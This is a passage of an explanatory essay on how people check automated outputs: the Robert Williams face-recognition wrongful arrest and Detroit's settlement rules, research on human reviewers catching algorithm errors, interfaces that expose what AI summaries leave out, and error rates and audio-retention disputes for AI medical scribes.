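Each search should return about ten wrong photos, plus the right one if that person is in the database. To average one false match in every ten searches, the operator would need an error rate of one in 100 million, and one in a million is already good. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) report in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that current algorithms can achieve one in a million on good photos while missing fewer than 1% of true matches.

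Some systems return a fixed number of photos instead. In 2019, each algorithm that the Michigan State Police ran on the state's own photos returned either 243 photos or none. Some photo always has the highest score, so a fixed-length list fills up even when the database has no photo of the right person.

### Robert Williams, ninth on one list and absent from the other

On 2 October 2018 a shoplifter in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Five months later the Detroit police sent three stills from the security video to the Michigan State Police. Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner there, chose one, cropped out the other people and ran a face recognition search. Her sworn account is in the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, represented Robert Williams, the man the police arrested.

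Coulson's search used three algorithms. One searched an FBI database and returned nothing, and she did not ask why. The other two, from the companies Rank One and NEC, searched the state's collection of driver's licence photos and mugshots, and each returned 243 photos. Williams was ninth on Rank One's list and did not appear on NEC's. Coulson knew this, but no protocol required her to act on it, and she told a lawyer that she had done nothing with the information.

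She compares the probe with each candidate feature by feature, including the corners of the eyes, the nostrils, the ears and the facial hair, and she said she ignores the scores printed below the photos. She typically works through about the first 25 photos when the probe is clear, and up to about 150 when it is poor. She could not recall how many she had compared in this case, or whether she had continued after reaching Williams. She writes up only the comparisons that produce a lead, so she kept no notes on the candidates she rejected. She found enough similarities in Williams to name him as an "investigative lead", by which she meant someone the police should look into further.

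The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives Williams's account of what happened next. Together with Coulson's testimony, it shows that very little of the search result reached the people who acted on it.

| Person | Information about the match |
|---|---|
| Coulson | Both lists of 243 photos, with scores |
| Peer reviewer at the state police | A lead report naming only Williams |
| Detroit detectives | The same lead report |
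| Line-up witness | Six photos, a still from the video, and word of a face recognition match |
| Magistrate | A warrant request citing a "hit" and the witness's choice |

The lead report carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. According to the complaint, the report gave no score and no other candidates, and the Detroit police asked for neither. Detective Donald Bussa, who took over the case in May 2019, put Williams's photo in a line-up with five others. He showed it to a loss-prevention contractor who had seen the thief only on the security video; store staff did not take part. Another detective had already told her about the match. With Bussa standing nearby, she compared the six photos with a still she had brought and picked Williams. Bussa did not mention in his warrant request that she was not an eyewitness.

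Police arrested Williams outside his home on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and children, and held him for about 30 hours. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. These are one side's allegations, and the city settled without admitting liability. But the word "hit" does appear in police records quoted in PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*, and the complaint quotes the police chief at the time calling the investigation "clearly sloppy".

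The contractor's choice added little support to the search result because she had largely repeated the software's comparison. The software had searched the state's photos for faces that resembled the still. A photo found this way is likely to resemble the still more closely than five photos chosen by other means, whether or not it shows the thief, so someone who compares the still with all six is likely to choose it. The agreement between the two Google answers about twins likewise added little, because both came from a single web page.

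Any algorithm can fail on a dark, partly covered face, so Williams's absence from NEC's list was only weak evidence in his favour, and his ninth place on the other list was only weak evidence against him. According to the complaint, the matching photo came from an expired licence, and the state also held a newer licence photo, which had not come up as a likely match. A detective who knew all this would have had good reason to look for other evidence before arranging a line-up. But only Coulson had the lists, and she did not check whether the licence was current.

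### What the settlement changed

Detroit and Williams settled in June 2024. The reporter Ed White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, put the payment to Williams at $300,000. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the new police rules, which the court can enforce for four years. For search results, they require the following:

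- Two examiners and a supervisor sign off on every lead.
- The paperwork shows the probe before and after any editing, and names anything that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light.
- It gives the date of the matching photo, and the number and dates of any other photos of the same person in the database.
- The lead report warns that any result is false if the suspect has no photo in the database.

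Before a line-up, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence independent of the search points to the suspect. The witness must have seen the suspect in person, and the police must not mention face recognition. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the witness at least six photos, one at a time, and the witness records how confident they are. None of the photos may be derived from the search. The police can no longer arrest someone based only on a lead and a line-up identification; they also need further independent evidence. They may now use face recognition only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion, so the watch theft would not qualify.

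The city also had to audit cases back to 2017 in which a search had led to an arrest or a warrant. In a statement to Michigan Public for *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the police said that after the Williams incident they had introduced a specific policy with three sign-offs. The ACLU's complaint dates the police's first face recognition rules to April 2019, before Bussa took over, and alleges that he ignored them.

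Under the rule about other photos, detectives would have learned about Williams's newer licence. But overall, the rules do more to stop the police from acting on a wrong lead than to help them recognise one. The new report form has a box for the number of photos on the candidate list, but none for the lead's rank or score, or for the other candidates. A detective could still receive the name of someone who ranked ninth on one list and was missing from another without learning either fact. The rules also don't specify whether the second examiner sees the whole list or only the chosen pair.

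### How often people catch a false match

In their 2026 paper, Edakoth and colleagues tested 801 people with no training in comparing faces. The test used errors that four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy made on good, passport-style photos of about 2,100 people. For each algorithm, the researchers calculated the score thresholds that would produce a false match in one of every 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 comparisons between different people. These four thresholds bounded three bands of scores, and the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people from each band to make the test as hard as possible.

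Each volunteer judged these nine false matches and three genuine ones, all from one algorithm. They rated each pair of photos on a seven-point scale, from certain that the photos showed different people to certain that they showed the same person. The researchers did not set a time limit or reveal what the algorithm had decided.

The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest, so the share of errors they caught fell from about 91% to 79%. (According to the paper's discussion, detection "dropped by more than half", but in its results the misses more than doubled.) The volunteers also failed to recognise a third of the genuine matches. The figures below for individual algorithms follow from the paper's sensitivity and bias measures.

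| False matches accepted | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Algorithm C | Algorithm D | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest band (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 6% | 7% | 11% | 10% | 8.5% |
| Middle band (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Strictest band (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000) | 16% | 24% | 29% | 17% | 21% |

Raising the threshold removes the pairs that the algorithm scores as least similar, and the few that remain tend to look alike to people too. A strict setting still lets fewer errors through overall. Out of a million comparisons between different people, about 900 fall in the loosest band and 9 in the strictest. At the measured rates, reviewers would accept about 77 of the 900 but only 2 of the 9. An organisation that measures its reviewers at a loose setting and then tightens the threshold may wrongly assume that they will still catch nine errors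 in ten.

In the strictest band, volunteers accepted nearly twice as many of algorithm C's errors as of algorithm A's. A buyer who compared only the algorithms' own accuracy would not see this difference. But the comparison used three pairs of photos per algorithm, so one unusually close resemblance could account for much of the difference.

Edakoth and colleagues tested single pairs, but an earlier study, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), tested candidate lists. It reproduced an Australian check for passport fraud in which software compares each applicant's photo with those of existing passport holders and lists possible matches. If the applicant already has a passport under another name, the old photo should appear on the list. The researchers showed 36 students a series of 300 applicants, each with eight photos that real software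 had selected from more than a million. Half of the lists included an earlier photo of the applicant, which for adults was almost ten years old on average. The students gave the right answer for 45% of adult applicants and 39% of children. They sometimes missed the applicant, chose the wrong person from a list that contained the applicant, or chose someone when the applicant was absent.

White and colleagues then tested passport staff. The 24 officers who check such lists as part of their job, and who had served for eight years on average, did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who have more training and compare faces in detail for much of the day, scored 20 percentage points higher than either group. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier test in which officers compared single photos with people standing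 in front of them and accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photos. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to length of service or training.

People may do worse still at catching errors when they can see the algorithm's answer, because of automation bias. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, showed people the decisions of a simulated face recognition system. Seeing these decisions improved people's accuracy, but they were never as accurate as the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often accepted its errors, even when it erred only on pairs that people normally judge correctly more than 89% of the time. A human check can therefore lower overall accuracy when the algorithm is better than the person checking it.

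### Rare errors and planted test items

White and colleagues put the applicant's earlier photo on half of the lists because they had limited time for testing. In real fraud checks, such photos are very rare, which probably makes officers miss a larger share of them. People who seldom find what they are looking for come to expect nothing, give up sooner, and want stronger evidence before they say yes. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did.

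In Edakoth and colleagues' study, three quarters of the pairs shown to volunteers were false matches, which the researchers acknowledge may have inclined the volunteers to answer "different". Reviewers at a border or a bank counter, where nearly everyone is who they claim to be, may accept more than 21% of the hardest errors.

Airport security has the same problem because screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. Software at many checkpoints therefore inserts images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags, and afterwards shows the screener that the item was a test. This way, screeners encounter more threats and learn at once when they have missed one, and their managers get a record of the misses.

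In 2013 Wolfe and other researchers tested the principle behind this on 125 newly trained American screeners, using simulated bags. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half of the bags contained one than when at most one in twenty did. After a session with frequent threats and feedback, they also did better on rare threats than before. The extra threats came in one block instead of being scattered through a shift, and the experiment did not establish how long the improvement lasts at a real checkpoint.

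Planted items could work for candidate lists too, but a passport office and a police force need different ones. A passport office would plant lists that contain an applicant's old photo under another name, because its officers rarely see a real case. A police force would also plant lists that are known not to include the right person, so that the correct answer is "no lead". If an examiner names somebody anyway, the supervisor learns of the false match without an innocent person going to jail.

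The test items must be as difficult as real errors, or good results will be weak evidence that reviewers catch those errors. Edakoth and colleagues choose pairs by score band, which is one way to match the difficulty to the threshold in use. The software must also remove every planted item before anyone acts on it. If frequent targets make passport officers more likely to say yes, they will stop more honest applicants, so managers need to count false alarms as well as misses.

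Mueller (2024) found in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* that an algorithm's advice can help people notice rare mismatches but can also bias them.

### Whether a longer list helps

A longer list is more likely to include the right person, whose photo the reviewer never sees if it falls just below the cut-off. But when the photos are good, the benefit of lengthening the list soon shrinks. In a US government benchmark that White and colleagues cite, leading algorithms searched 1.6 million mugshots and placed the right person in the top ten for 80% to 97% of the people they looked for. A list longer than ten could therefore help with at most the remaining 3% to 20%, and algorithms have improved since.

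Every extra photo is also another chance to make a mistake. If the right person is not in the database and an examiner has, say, a 1% chance of wrongly accepting any one photo, the chance of at least one false match is 8% for a list of eight photos, 22% for 25 and 78% for 150. These figures overstate the danger of long lists, because photos lower down usually look less like the probe. However, Coulson would go as far as about 150 photos when the probe was poor, which is also when it is hardest to tell a look-alike from the right person.

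White and colleagues always used eight photos and Edakoth and colleagues used single pairs, so neither study measured the effect of list length. That effect probably depends on what the reviewer can check besides the face. Bussa believed that the watch thief had also robbed other shops, according to the ACLU's complaint, and the police had a licence plate from those thefts that had no connection to Williams. A detective with evidence like that could quickly rule out most of a list of 20 names. Otherwise, a longer list only adds more faces to compare with the same blurred still and exposes more innocent people to investigation.

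The order of the list also matters. In one experiment, fingerprint examiners, who work from similar lists, spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one. Some examiners have proposed hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates. For peer review, a police force could give the second examiner a short, shuffled list that doesn't mark the first examiner's choice, much as the expert in the chicken case judged documents without knowing which group they came from. Coulson's peer reviewer only had to decide whether Williams resembled the man in the still. With a shuffled list, the reviewer might have picked someone else or nobody, and that disagreement would have been on record before the report went to Detroit.

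## Summaries: showing the whole document or every draft instead

The examiner who named Robert Williams could scroll through the 242 other photos on the same list, but the reader of a summary sees only the finished text, with no list of alternatives and no sign of what the software left out. If the summary omits an exception to a rule, for example, the reader can't tell from the text that the exception exists.

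Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024), in *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*, distinguish omissions from hallucinations, where a summary includes something that isn't in the document, and misrepresentations, where a paraphrase shifts the meaning. Glassman and colleagues give an example of misrepresentation from American contracts, where lawyers read "hereby assign" as transferring a patent now and "agree to assign" as only promising to transfer it. A careful reader may find an invented claim odd enough to check, but is less likely to notice an omission because the summary contains no sign of it.

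The only complete check on a summary is to read the whole document, which defeats the summary's purpose. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), researchers put AI-generated summaries above the results of an academic search engine. Eight of the participants who liked the summaries mentioned speed or ease. One who preferred the ordinary results page said the summary felt redundant because they would have to check it anyway.

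### How a reader fills the gap

Google's answer to the search about twins and a mother's age left out the restriction to assisted reproduction and the higher rate for women under 35. Glassman and colleagues point out that readers will supply the missing rate from their own expectations, perhaps without noticing. Most people meet twins too rarely to guess a rate near 6%, so they would assume a much lower rate for younger women than for older ones and infer a rise with age that the figures on the source page didn't show.

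Glassman and colleagues call an interface *AI-resilient* if it helps people notice and judge the software's choices, ideally without much extra effort. Under their stricter definition, a reader has enough context only when no further information would change their mind. The twins answer met neither standard, because the restriction appeared only on the source page. The searcher happened to follow a link that opened the page at the quoted passage, and the missing facts were close by. She might never have seen them if they had been further down.

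A second AI could list what a summary leaves out, but it would make mistakes of its own and would need to know who is reading. The figures for assisted reproduction would have been right for a woman about to start fertility treatment, and the searcher had typed nothing to show that she wanted different figures.

### Dimming the less important words

Gu and colleagues' software, *Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation*, displays the full original document instead of a summary and changes only the shade of the words. The most important words are black, and less important words are in progressively lighter shades of grey, the lightest of which is still legible. The software processes one paragraph at a time.

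1. It asks GPT-4, a language model, for eight shortened versions of the paragraph. The model may delete words that add little to the meaning, but may not add or change any.
2. It compares each version with the text it started from, takes out any words the model added and restores any it replaced.
3. It scores each version on four measures and averages them: closeness in meaning to the original paragraph, closeness to a target length of 85% of the previous version, how little the model had reworded, and grammar, which GPT-4 grades.
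4. It keeps the version with the highest score and repeats the process on that one.
5. It stops when none of the eight new versions is any shorter.

Words deleted in the first round get the palest grey, words deleted later get darker greys, and words that survive every round stay black. If each round meets its target of keeping 85% of the words, about 44% are still black after five rounds.

Suppose a lease says, "The tenant must, except in an emergency, give the landlord at least 30 days' written notice before starting any repairs." The first round might delete "at least" and "any", the second "except in an emergency", and the third "written". The reader sees only the full sentence, in four shades, with the words deleted first in the palest shade and the words that survive every round in black. The black words read, "The tenant must give the landlord 30 days' notice before starting repairs."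 Every intermediate version is also a proper sentence, so a reader can choose any shade, skip everything paler, and still read normally.

This design prevents two of the three kinds of error because the software neither adds nor rewords anything. The third kind is omission, but the text the software would leave out appears in grey, so the reader can see it and read it anyway.

### What the reading experiments measured

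Gu and colleagues tested the idea on passages of about 450 words from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Each passage had four comprehension questions, and participants had up to ten minutes.

In the first experiment, a person picked the best of GPT-4's versions and corrected them by hand. Eighteen people each read one plain passage, one dimmed passage, and one dimmed passage with a slider that could hide the paler words completely. With ordinary dimming, they finished in 7.9 minutes on average, compared with 9.3 for plain text, and scored about half a question higher, though the difference in scores could be due to chance. With the slider, they scored about three quarters of a question higher than with plain text, which was statistically significant, but they were not significantly faster. Gu and colleagues still dropped the slider, partly because readers can't notice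 when a word has been wrongly hidden.

The second experiment tested the fully automatic version with 18 new people. It also tested an older method that dims words according to how often they occur. Both methods dimmed a similar share of the words, so any difference between them came from which words they dimmed. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | Plain text | Grammar-preserving dimming | Dimming by word frequency |
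|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9 min 15 s | 8 min 7 s | 9 min 30 s |
| Comprehension score | – | Higher than plain text | Lower than plain text |
| "Mentally demanding" | 5.1 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| "The choice of what to gray out made sense" | – | 5.9 | 2.4 |

Afterwards, participants saw two dimmed versions of the same passage. The black text had to be grammatical in only one of them. Fifteen of the 18 participants noticed a difference, and all 15 preferred the grammatical version. Nobody took a comprehension test with the ungrammatical version, so the evidence that grammar matters comes only from participants' stated preferences.

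The gains are encouraging for such a small change to the page, but both experiments had few participants, who were young, fluent readers from one university's mailing lists. The researchers ran the software in advance, and it took two to three minutes to prepare each passage, though newer models may well be faster.

### Whether dimming meets its authors' own standard

Glassman and colleagues, who include the lead author of the dimming paper, write that the design "fully satisfies" their requirement. They argue that participants, because they did not read a summary, did not suffer from any choices they couldn't recognise and recover from. That follows only if people read the grey words, or at least look at them long enough to see that they matter. The experiments did not use eye tracking, so nobody knows how much of the grey text people read. Several participants said they skipped it, and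 one said they could "completely skip words in gray". A tenant with a burst pipe who reads the lease that way will miss the exception for emergencies, as they would if a bad summary left it out.

The comprehension test could not have revealed this problem, because GRE questions tell readers what to look for and let them go back to the passage to find it. Someone reading a lease has no such questions and may not suspect that an exception exists. The slider results also suggest that the test doesn't measure whether people notice a wrongly dimmed word. The version that let readers hide words had the largest gain in comprehension over plain text, even though hiding words destroys the protection, according to the paper.

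Dimming by word frequency raises a further doubt, because participants understood less with it than with plain text, even though every word was still there to read. They also recognized that its choices were poor, rating them 2.4 out of 7. This suggests that ignoring bad dimming takes effort, though the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045) and concerns a cruder method.

One participant complained that the software had dimmed transition words and made the logic of a sentence harder to follow. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that readers can notice and overrule a choice they dislike. The complaint supports the design by showing that readers can notice such choices, but it doesn't show how often they do. Researchers could measure this by planting an important qualification among the dimmed words and comparing how many readers catch it with dimming, with plain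 text and with a summary.

Lawyers have raised the same worry. For *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) demonstrated the dimming to 22 legal professionals, using computer science papers as the sample text. Nine feared missing something important in the grey words, such as "at least" or the difference between "must" and "may". One called the tool "totally useless", because lawyers have to read every word. Another would use it only to refresh their memory after a full reading. Two suggested further tests of how well people understand a dimmed text, including one comparing the emphasised words alone with the full text.

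Fourteen of the participants compared dimming the less important text with AI-generated summaries, and ten preferred the dimming. One said that with a summary, "I don't know what got left out". The four who preferred summaries wanted interpretation or a clear-cut answer. One of these four could not stop reading the grey words, so the dimming hid nothing from them, but it saved them no time and made the page harder to read than before. Other comments suggest that people would let the tool decide more for them than its designers intended. One lawyer liked not having to decide what mattered ("you've made those calls"), and several asked for a button to hide the less important text.

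Reading time also limits the method. At 240 words a minute, a 10,000-word contract takes about 42 minutes to read. If 44% of the words are black and the reader skips the rest, it takes 18 minutes, while a 300-word summary takes little more than one. In the second experiment, people saved about 12% of their total time, including time spent on the questions. Dimming therefore suits documents that people would otherwise read or skim, but it can't replace summaries of documents that nobody has time to open.

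### Lining up the sentences of fifty answers

Another approach is to have a model answer the same question many times and show all the answers. A detail missing from one may turn up in another, and disagreements give the reader a reason to look further. But fifty similar answers are a lot of text to read and compare. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, interviewed eight people who build or study systems based on language models. All of them inspected outputs by hand, many with spreadsheets, and one start-up founder had printed and read a thousand.

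Gero and colleagues wrote an algorithm, *Positional Diction Clustering*, that finds sentences doing the same job in different answers. It first measures how many words two sentences X and Y share:

overlap = (words of X that appear in Y + words of Y that appear in X) ÷ (words in X + words in Y)

"The recommended dose is 0.4 milligrams a day" and "The recommended dose is 4 milligrams a day" each have eight words and share seven, so their overlap is 14 ÷ 16, or 0.875. The algorithm multiplies the overlap by 1.5 and adds a score for how similar the sentences' positions are within their answers. If the total exceeds 1.2, the two sentences become candidates for the same group. The algorithm starts with the most similar pair and works downwards, merging groups only when at least 70% of the sentences in the result come from different answers. A sentence with no counterpart stays on its own.

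Readers can view the groups in two ways. A grid shows the answers side by side, such as with one column per model, and highlights matching sentences in the same colour. An interleaved view lists all the sentences of a group together, with a coloured square to show which model or prompt each came from. A word turns grey if it matches the word in the same position in the line above. In the dose example, only the "4" in the second sentence would stay dark, so a reader would easily notice it. But an extra word near the start would shift the position of every word after it and leave most of the sentence dark.

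The threshold is also quite loose for sentences in the same place in their answers. If the position score runs from 0 to 1, these sentences need an overlap of only about 0.13 to be grouped, or roughly two shared words in sentences of fifteen. Sentences at opposite ends of their answers need 0.8. This may be one reason groups sometimes grew so large that users couldn't tell why two sentences were together.

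### More differences found, in more time

Gero and colleagues tested the interface with 24 graduate students, comparing it with a plain list of answers that readers could group by model and collapse. In one task, the students chose and edited one of nine rewrites of an email. The interface did not significantly change how long they took or how satisfied they were with the result, probably because nine short emails are easy to read in full.

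In the other task, the students had up to ten minutes to list differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. The models had been asked to explain how to skim a book or how to prepare for an exam in under 100 words. The students listed significantly more differences with the new interface, and most found it easier and less overwhelming. They also spent longer on the task with it, 9.7 minutes against 8.8, and those who spent more time tended to list more differences. Gero and colleagues suggest that the new interface kept them more engaged, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. The score was the number of differences listed, apparently whether or not each was real. The interface also had other aids, such as highlighting for identical phrases, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of aligning sentences, although the students used the grid with matching sentences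 most and liked it best.

None of this tested whether people find an error or an omission, though one of the eight case studies comes closer. A participant writing a prompt for a web application looked at 50 answers and found one failure that would have broken the application. Ten answers would probably not have revealed it. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 18% with 10 answers and 64% with 50.

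The same arithmetic applies to omissions, so showing many drafts reveals only those that a model makes inconsistently. Suppose that one in five of a model's answers about twins mentioned assisted reproduction. Ten independent answers would then include at least one mention 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But if the model always leaves it out, a thousand answers will agree and all be misleading, much as Google's two answers were. Adding answers from other models helps only if some of those models mention it.

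Alignment can also encourage skipping. One student said that on seeing a sentence highlighted as similar to earlier ones, "I didn't read the sentence completely". Skipping saves time when the sentences are equivalent but is dangerous when they differ by a "not". A lawyer in the case studies instead read closely within a group, because a changed adjective can matter in a trademark dispute. She missed having the surrounding text in the interleaved view, and could not imagine looking at more than 20 answers at once. With poems and stories, the answers varied so much that the software found nothing to align.

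### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly extended the two designs, and no independent group appears to have repeated the original experiments. The closest to an outside test is *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which combines both ideas in a tool for people who rate AI answers for training. The tool splits two answers into short claims, dims those less relevant to the question, and links similar claims across the answers. In an online study with 160 people, it raised accuracy by about 5% on average, and by 6.4% when people were unsure, but they took 18 seconds longer. Accuracy meant picking the answer that people had preferred in an existing set of ratings, so the study shows that the tool helped people compare answers, but not necessarily that it helped them notice missing facts. Shi and colleagues say the tool is poorly suited to judging tone or coherence, which are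 lost when an answer is split into claims.

AbstractExplorer, from the research group that developed the dimming, aligns sentences across the abstracts of many scientific papers and colours them by role. The lawyers Swoopes and colleagues interviewed thought it could help with contracts and collections of standard clauses, where an unusual clause would stand out against the normal wording. One lawyer wanted to see fewer results at once.

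*Evalet* (2025) compares fragments of outputs instead of whole outputs and displays them according to what each fragment does. This may scale better than reading fifty answers in full, but such an overview can bring back the original problem. Glassman and colleagues object to maps that show every document as a dot, because a dot shows none of the document's text. They compare finding two documents that the software has wrongly placed far apart to the memory game in which players turn over one card at a time.

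All these tools look for structure in text that already exists. *Open Response Explorer* (2026), which presents a writing system for student assignments, makes the same observation about earlier work. Fixing the structure beforehand might help more with omissions. If every answer with statistics had to include a line headed "People covered", the twins answer would have had to show either "women using assisted reproduction" or a blank, which a reader can see. The line could still be wrong, and it helps only with omissions that somebody foresaw.

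## AI-written medical notes: keeping the recording and linking to it

An *AI scribe* is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinician's note. The draft is a summary, so it can omit things, as Google's answer about twins did. The clinician can compare the draft with what they remember of the conversation, but a specialist who opens the record a month later has only the note. The clinician therefore has to catch any silent error before signing. Whether they have anything besides memory to check the draft against depends on what the scribe company keeps.

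### From speech to a signed note

Speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript. A language model then selects what belongs in the medical record and rewrites it under headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician edits and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the patient's record.

Some errors in the first step are easy to spot. In a Dutch-speaking heart clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, the software turned pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid, into the Dutch for "plant care", and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a remark that the patient was having no fun. Speech recognition can also invent fluent sentences that nobody spoke. OpenAI's speech model Whisper became known for this in 2024, when Allison Koenecke, Mona Sloane and other researchers found 187 inventions in more than 13,000 short audio clips. *OpenAI's transcription tool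 hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reports that they judged nearly 40% of the inventions harmful or concerning. In one case, Whisper made up a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics". Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper* calculates that, at a rate of 1% per segment, a conversation of 100 segments has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no invention. These figures describe Whisper as it was then, not the scribes now on sale.

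The second step can change the meaning of a correct transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and compared the 565 resulting notes with the transcripts. The table shows some of the errors they found. Two of the products worked from audio, so a few of these errors may have started as transcription errors.

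| Type of error | In the consultation | In the draft note |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A telephone call, with no examination | Examination findings for a rash |
| Reversed negation | Inflamed knees, with swelling and redness | Patient denies swelling and redness |
| Omission | The clinician tells the patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis | Advice, but no diagnosis |
| Wrong attribution | Cancer in the patient's maternal grandmother | Cancer in the patient's mother |
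| Plan recorded as done | A heart tracing (ECG) still to be booked | ECG performed that day |
| Ignored correction | The clinician mentions a thumb splint, then replaces it with a wrist brace | Thumb splint applied |

Every entry in the right-hand column would look ordinary to someone who had not been there.

### How often the notes are wrong

Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31% of the notes. The figure is 25% without the invented names, sexes and calendar dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have filled in correctly. The consultations were recorded with actors, taken from US research data or written for the study, so the rate in real clinics may differ.

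The error count also depends heavily on how reviewers count. One AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors and discarded more than half as unimportant. Two models then tried to refute each of the remaining 5,898, and a third settled disagreements, which left 618. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 of these in a blind check, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But when the researchers varied the reviewing standard on a fifth of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. When a company quotes an error rate, a hospital should therefore ask how the company counted errors.

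Omissions make up 23% of the errors in this audit, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap largely to their own strict rules, under which a fact counted as recorded if it appeared anywhere in the note, even under the wrong heading. The share of notes with an omission is closer, at 15% in this audit and 18% in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a pilot in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe and assessed 356 of them. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a 2025 comparison of six scribes, found that all six left something out.

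Error rates look much lower when counted per sentence. Asgari and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 12,999 sentences written by language models and found that 1.47% contained inventions. The models had also wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44% of the inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If inventions occur independently across sentences, a 20-sentence note has about a 26% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁰).

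Notes written by clinicians have errors too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the audit, AI models compared 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, and an average of seven to eleven. Many were omissions, which can be justified in a concise note. Direct comparisons of the quality of AI and clinician notes have had conflicting results. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that AI notes did especially badly on thoroughness and organisation, while the review *For the record* finds that AI notes score well on both. Much of this research uses versions of one rating scale, and in a 2017 study cited by Fox and colleagues, two ratings of the same 220 emergency notes on that scale had a correlation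 of only 0.07.

### The dispute over Nabla's deleted recordings

In October 2024 Burke and Schellmann reported for the Associated Press that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a scribe from the company Nabla, built on Whisper. Nabla's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, said the tool erased the original audio for "data safety reasons". This meant nobody could check a transcript against what the patient had said. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, said that errors can't be caught if this "ground truth" is taken away.

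The argument for deleting recordings of consultations is that they can do great harm if the wrong people get them. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), policy analyst Nicole Alvarez points out that a record of someone's lowest moments can be used against them in ways that a blood pressure reading can't. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California lawmaker, refused to sign a form that would have let her child's health network share the audio of an appointment with technology companies.

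Nabla (2024) replied two days after the report, saying it had trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical conversations to suppress invented text. It also splits each draft into single facts and uses a language model to look for evidence of each in the transcript and the patient's details. Nabla thought storing every recording by default would raise more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. Clinicians could instead choose to store the audio of a particular consultation if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed. Otherwise, Nabla relied on clinicians to review the note soon after the visit, when they would remember it as well as if they were writing the note from scratch.

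The fact-by-fact check helps catch errors in the second step, but it can't catch speech that the first step invented, because it treats the transcript as true. Relying on the clinician's memory is reasonable on the day of the visit, but a clinician who reads a fluent draft first is no longer recalling the conversation unaided. Nabla also argued that users had never reported invented text as a significant issue in nine million consultations, but this was its weakest argument because users can report only the errors they notice.

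A few days later, Nabla (2024) ran the 187 clips from the Whisper study through its own model and concluded that the model was immune to the problem. But the researchers had collected those clips because Whisper failed on them. A different model may fail on other clips, and this test did not measure how often.

Retention still varies by company. Nabla now says it processes audio in small chunks and discards each one, so the full recording never exists on its servers. It keeps transcripts and notes for 14 days by default. A clinician who reports a problem can attach the last two minutes of audio, with identifying details beeped out, according to Nabla's *Feedback*. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, stores recordings from the scribe Abridge for at most 14 days, according to a statement to American Community Media that The Markup published. Heidi's *What is Data Storage in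 Healthcare?* says customers can keep transcripts for 1 to 90 days. Nextvisit AI's *How Long Is Recorded Audio Stored?* lists a 30-day retention period for audio, except in live transcription, which saves none.

Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* is inconsistent about whether the company keeps audio recordings. One answer says that it doesn't retain audio after processing, and another says that it retains audio for up to 90 days to support the service. In either case, nurses can read the transcript but can't play the recording, so they can't use it as a backup output.

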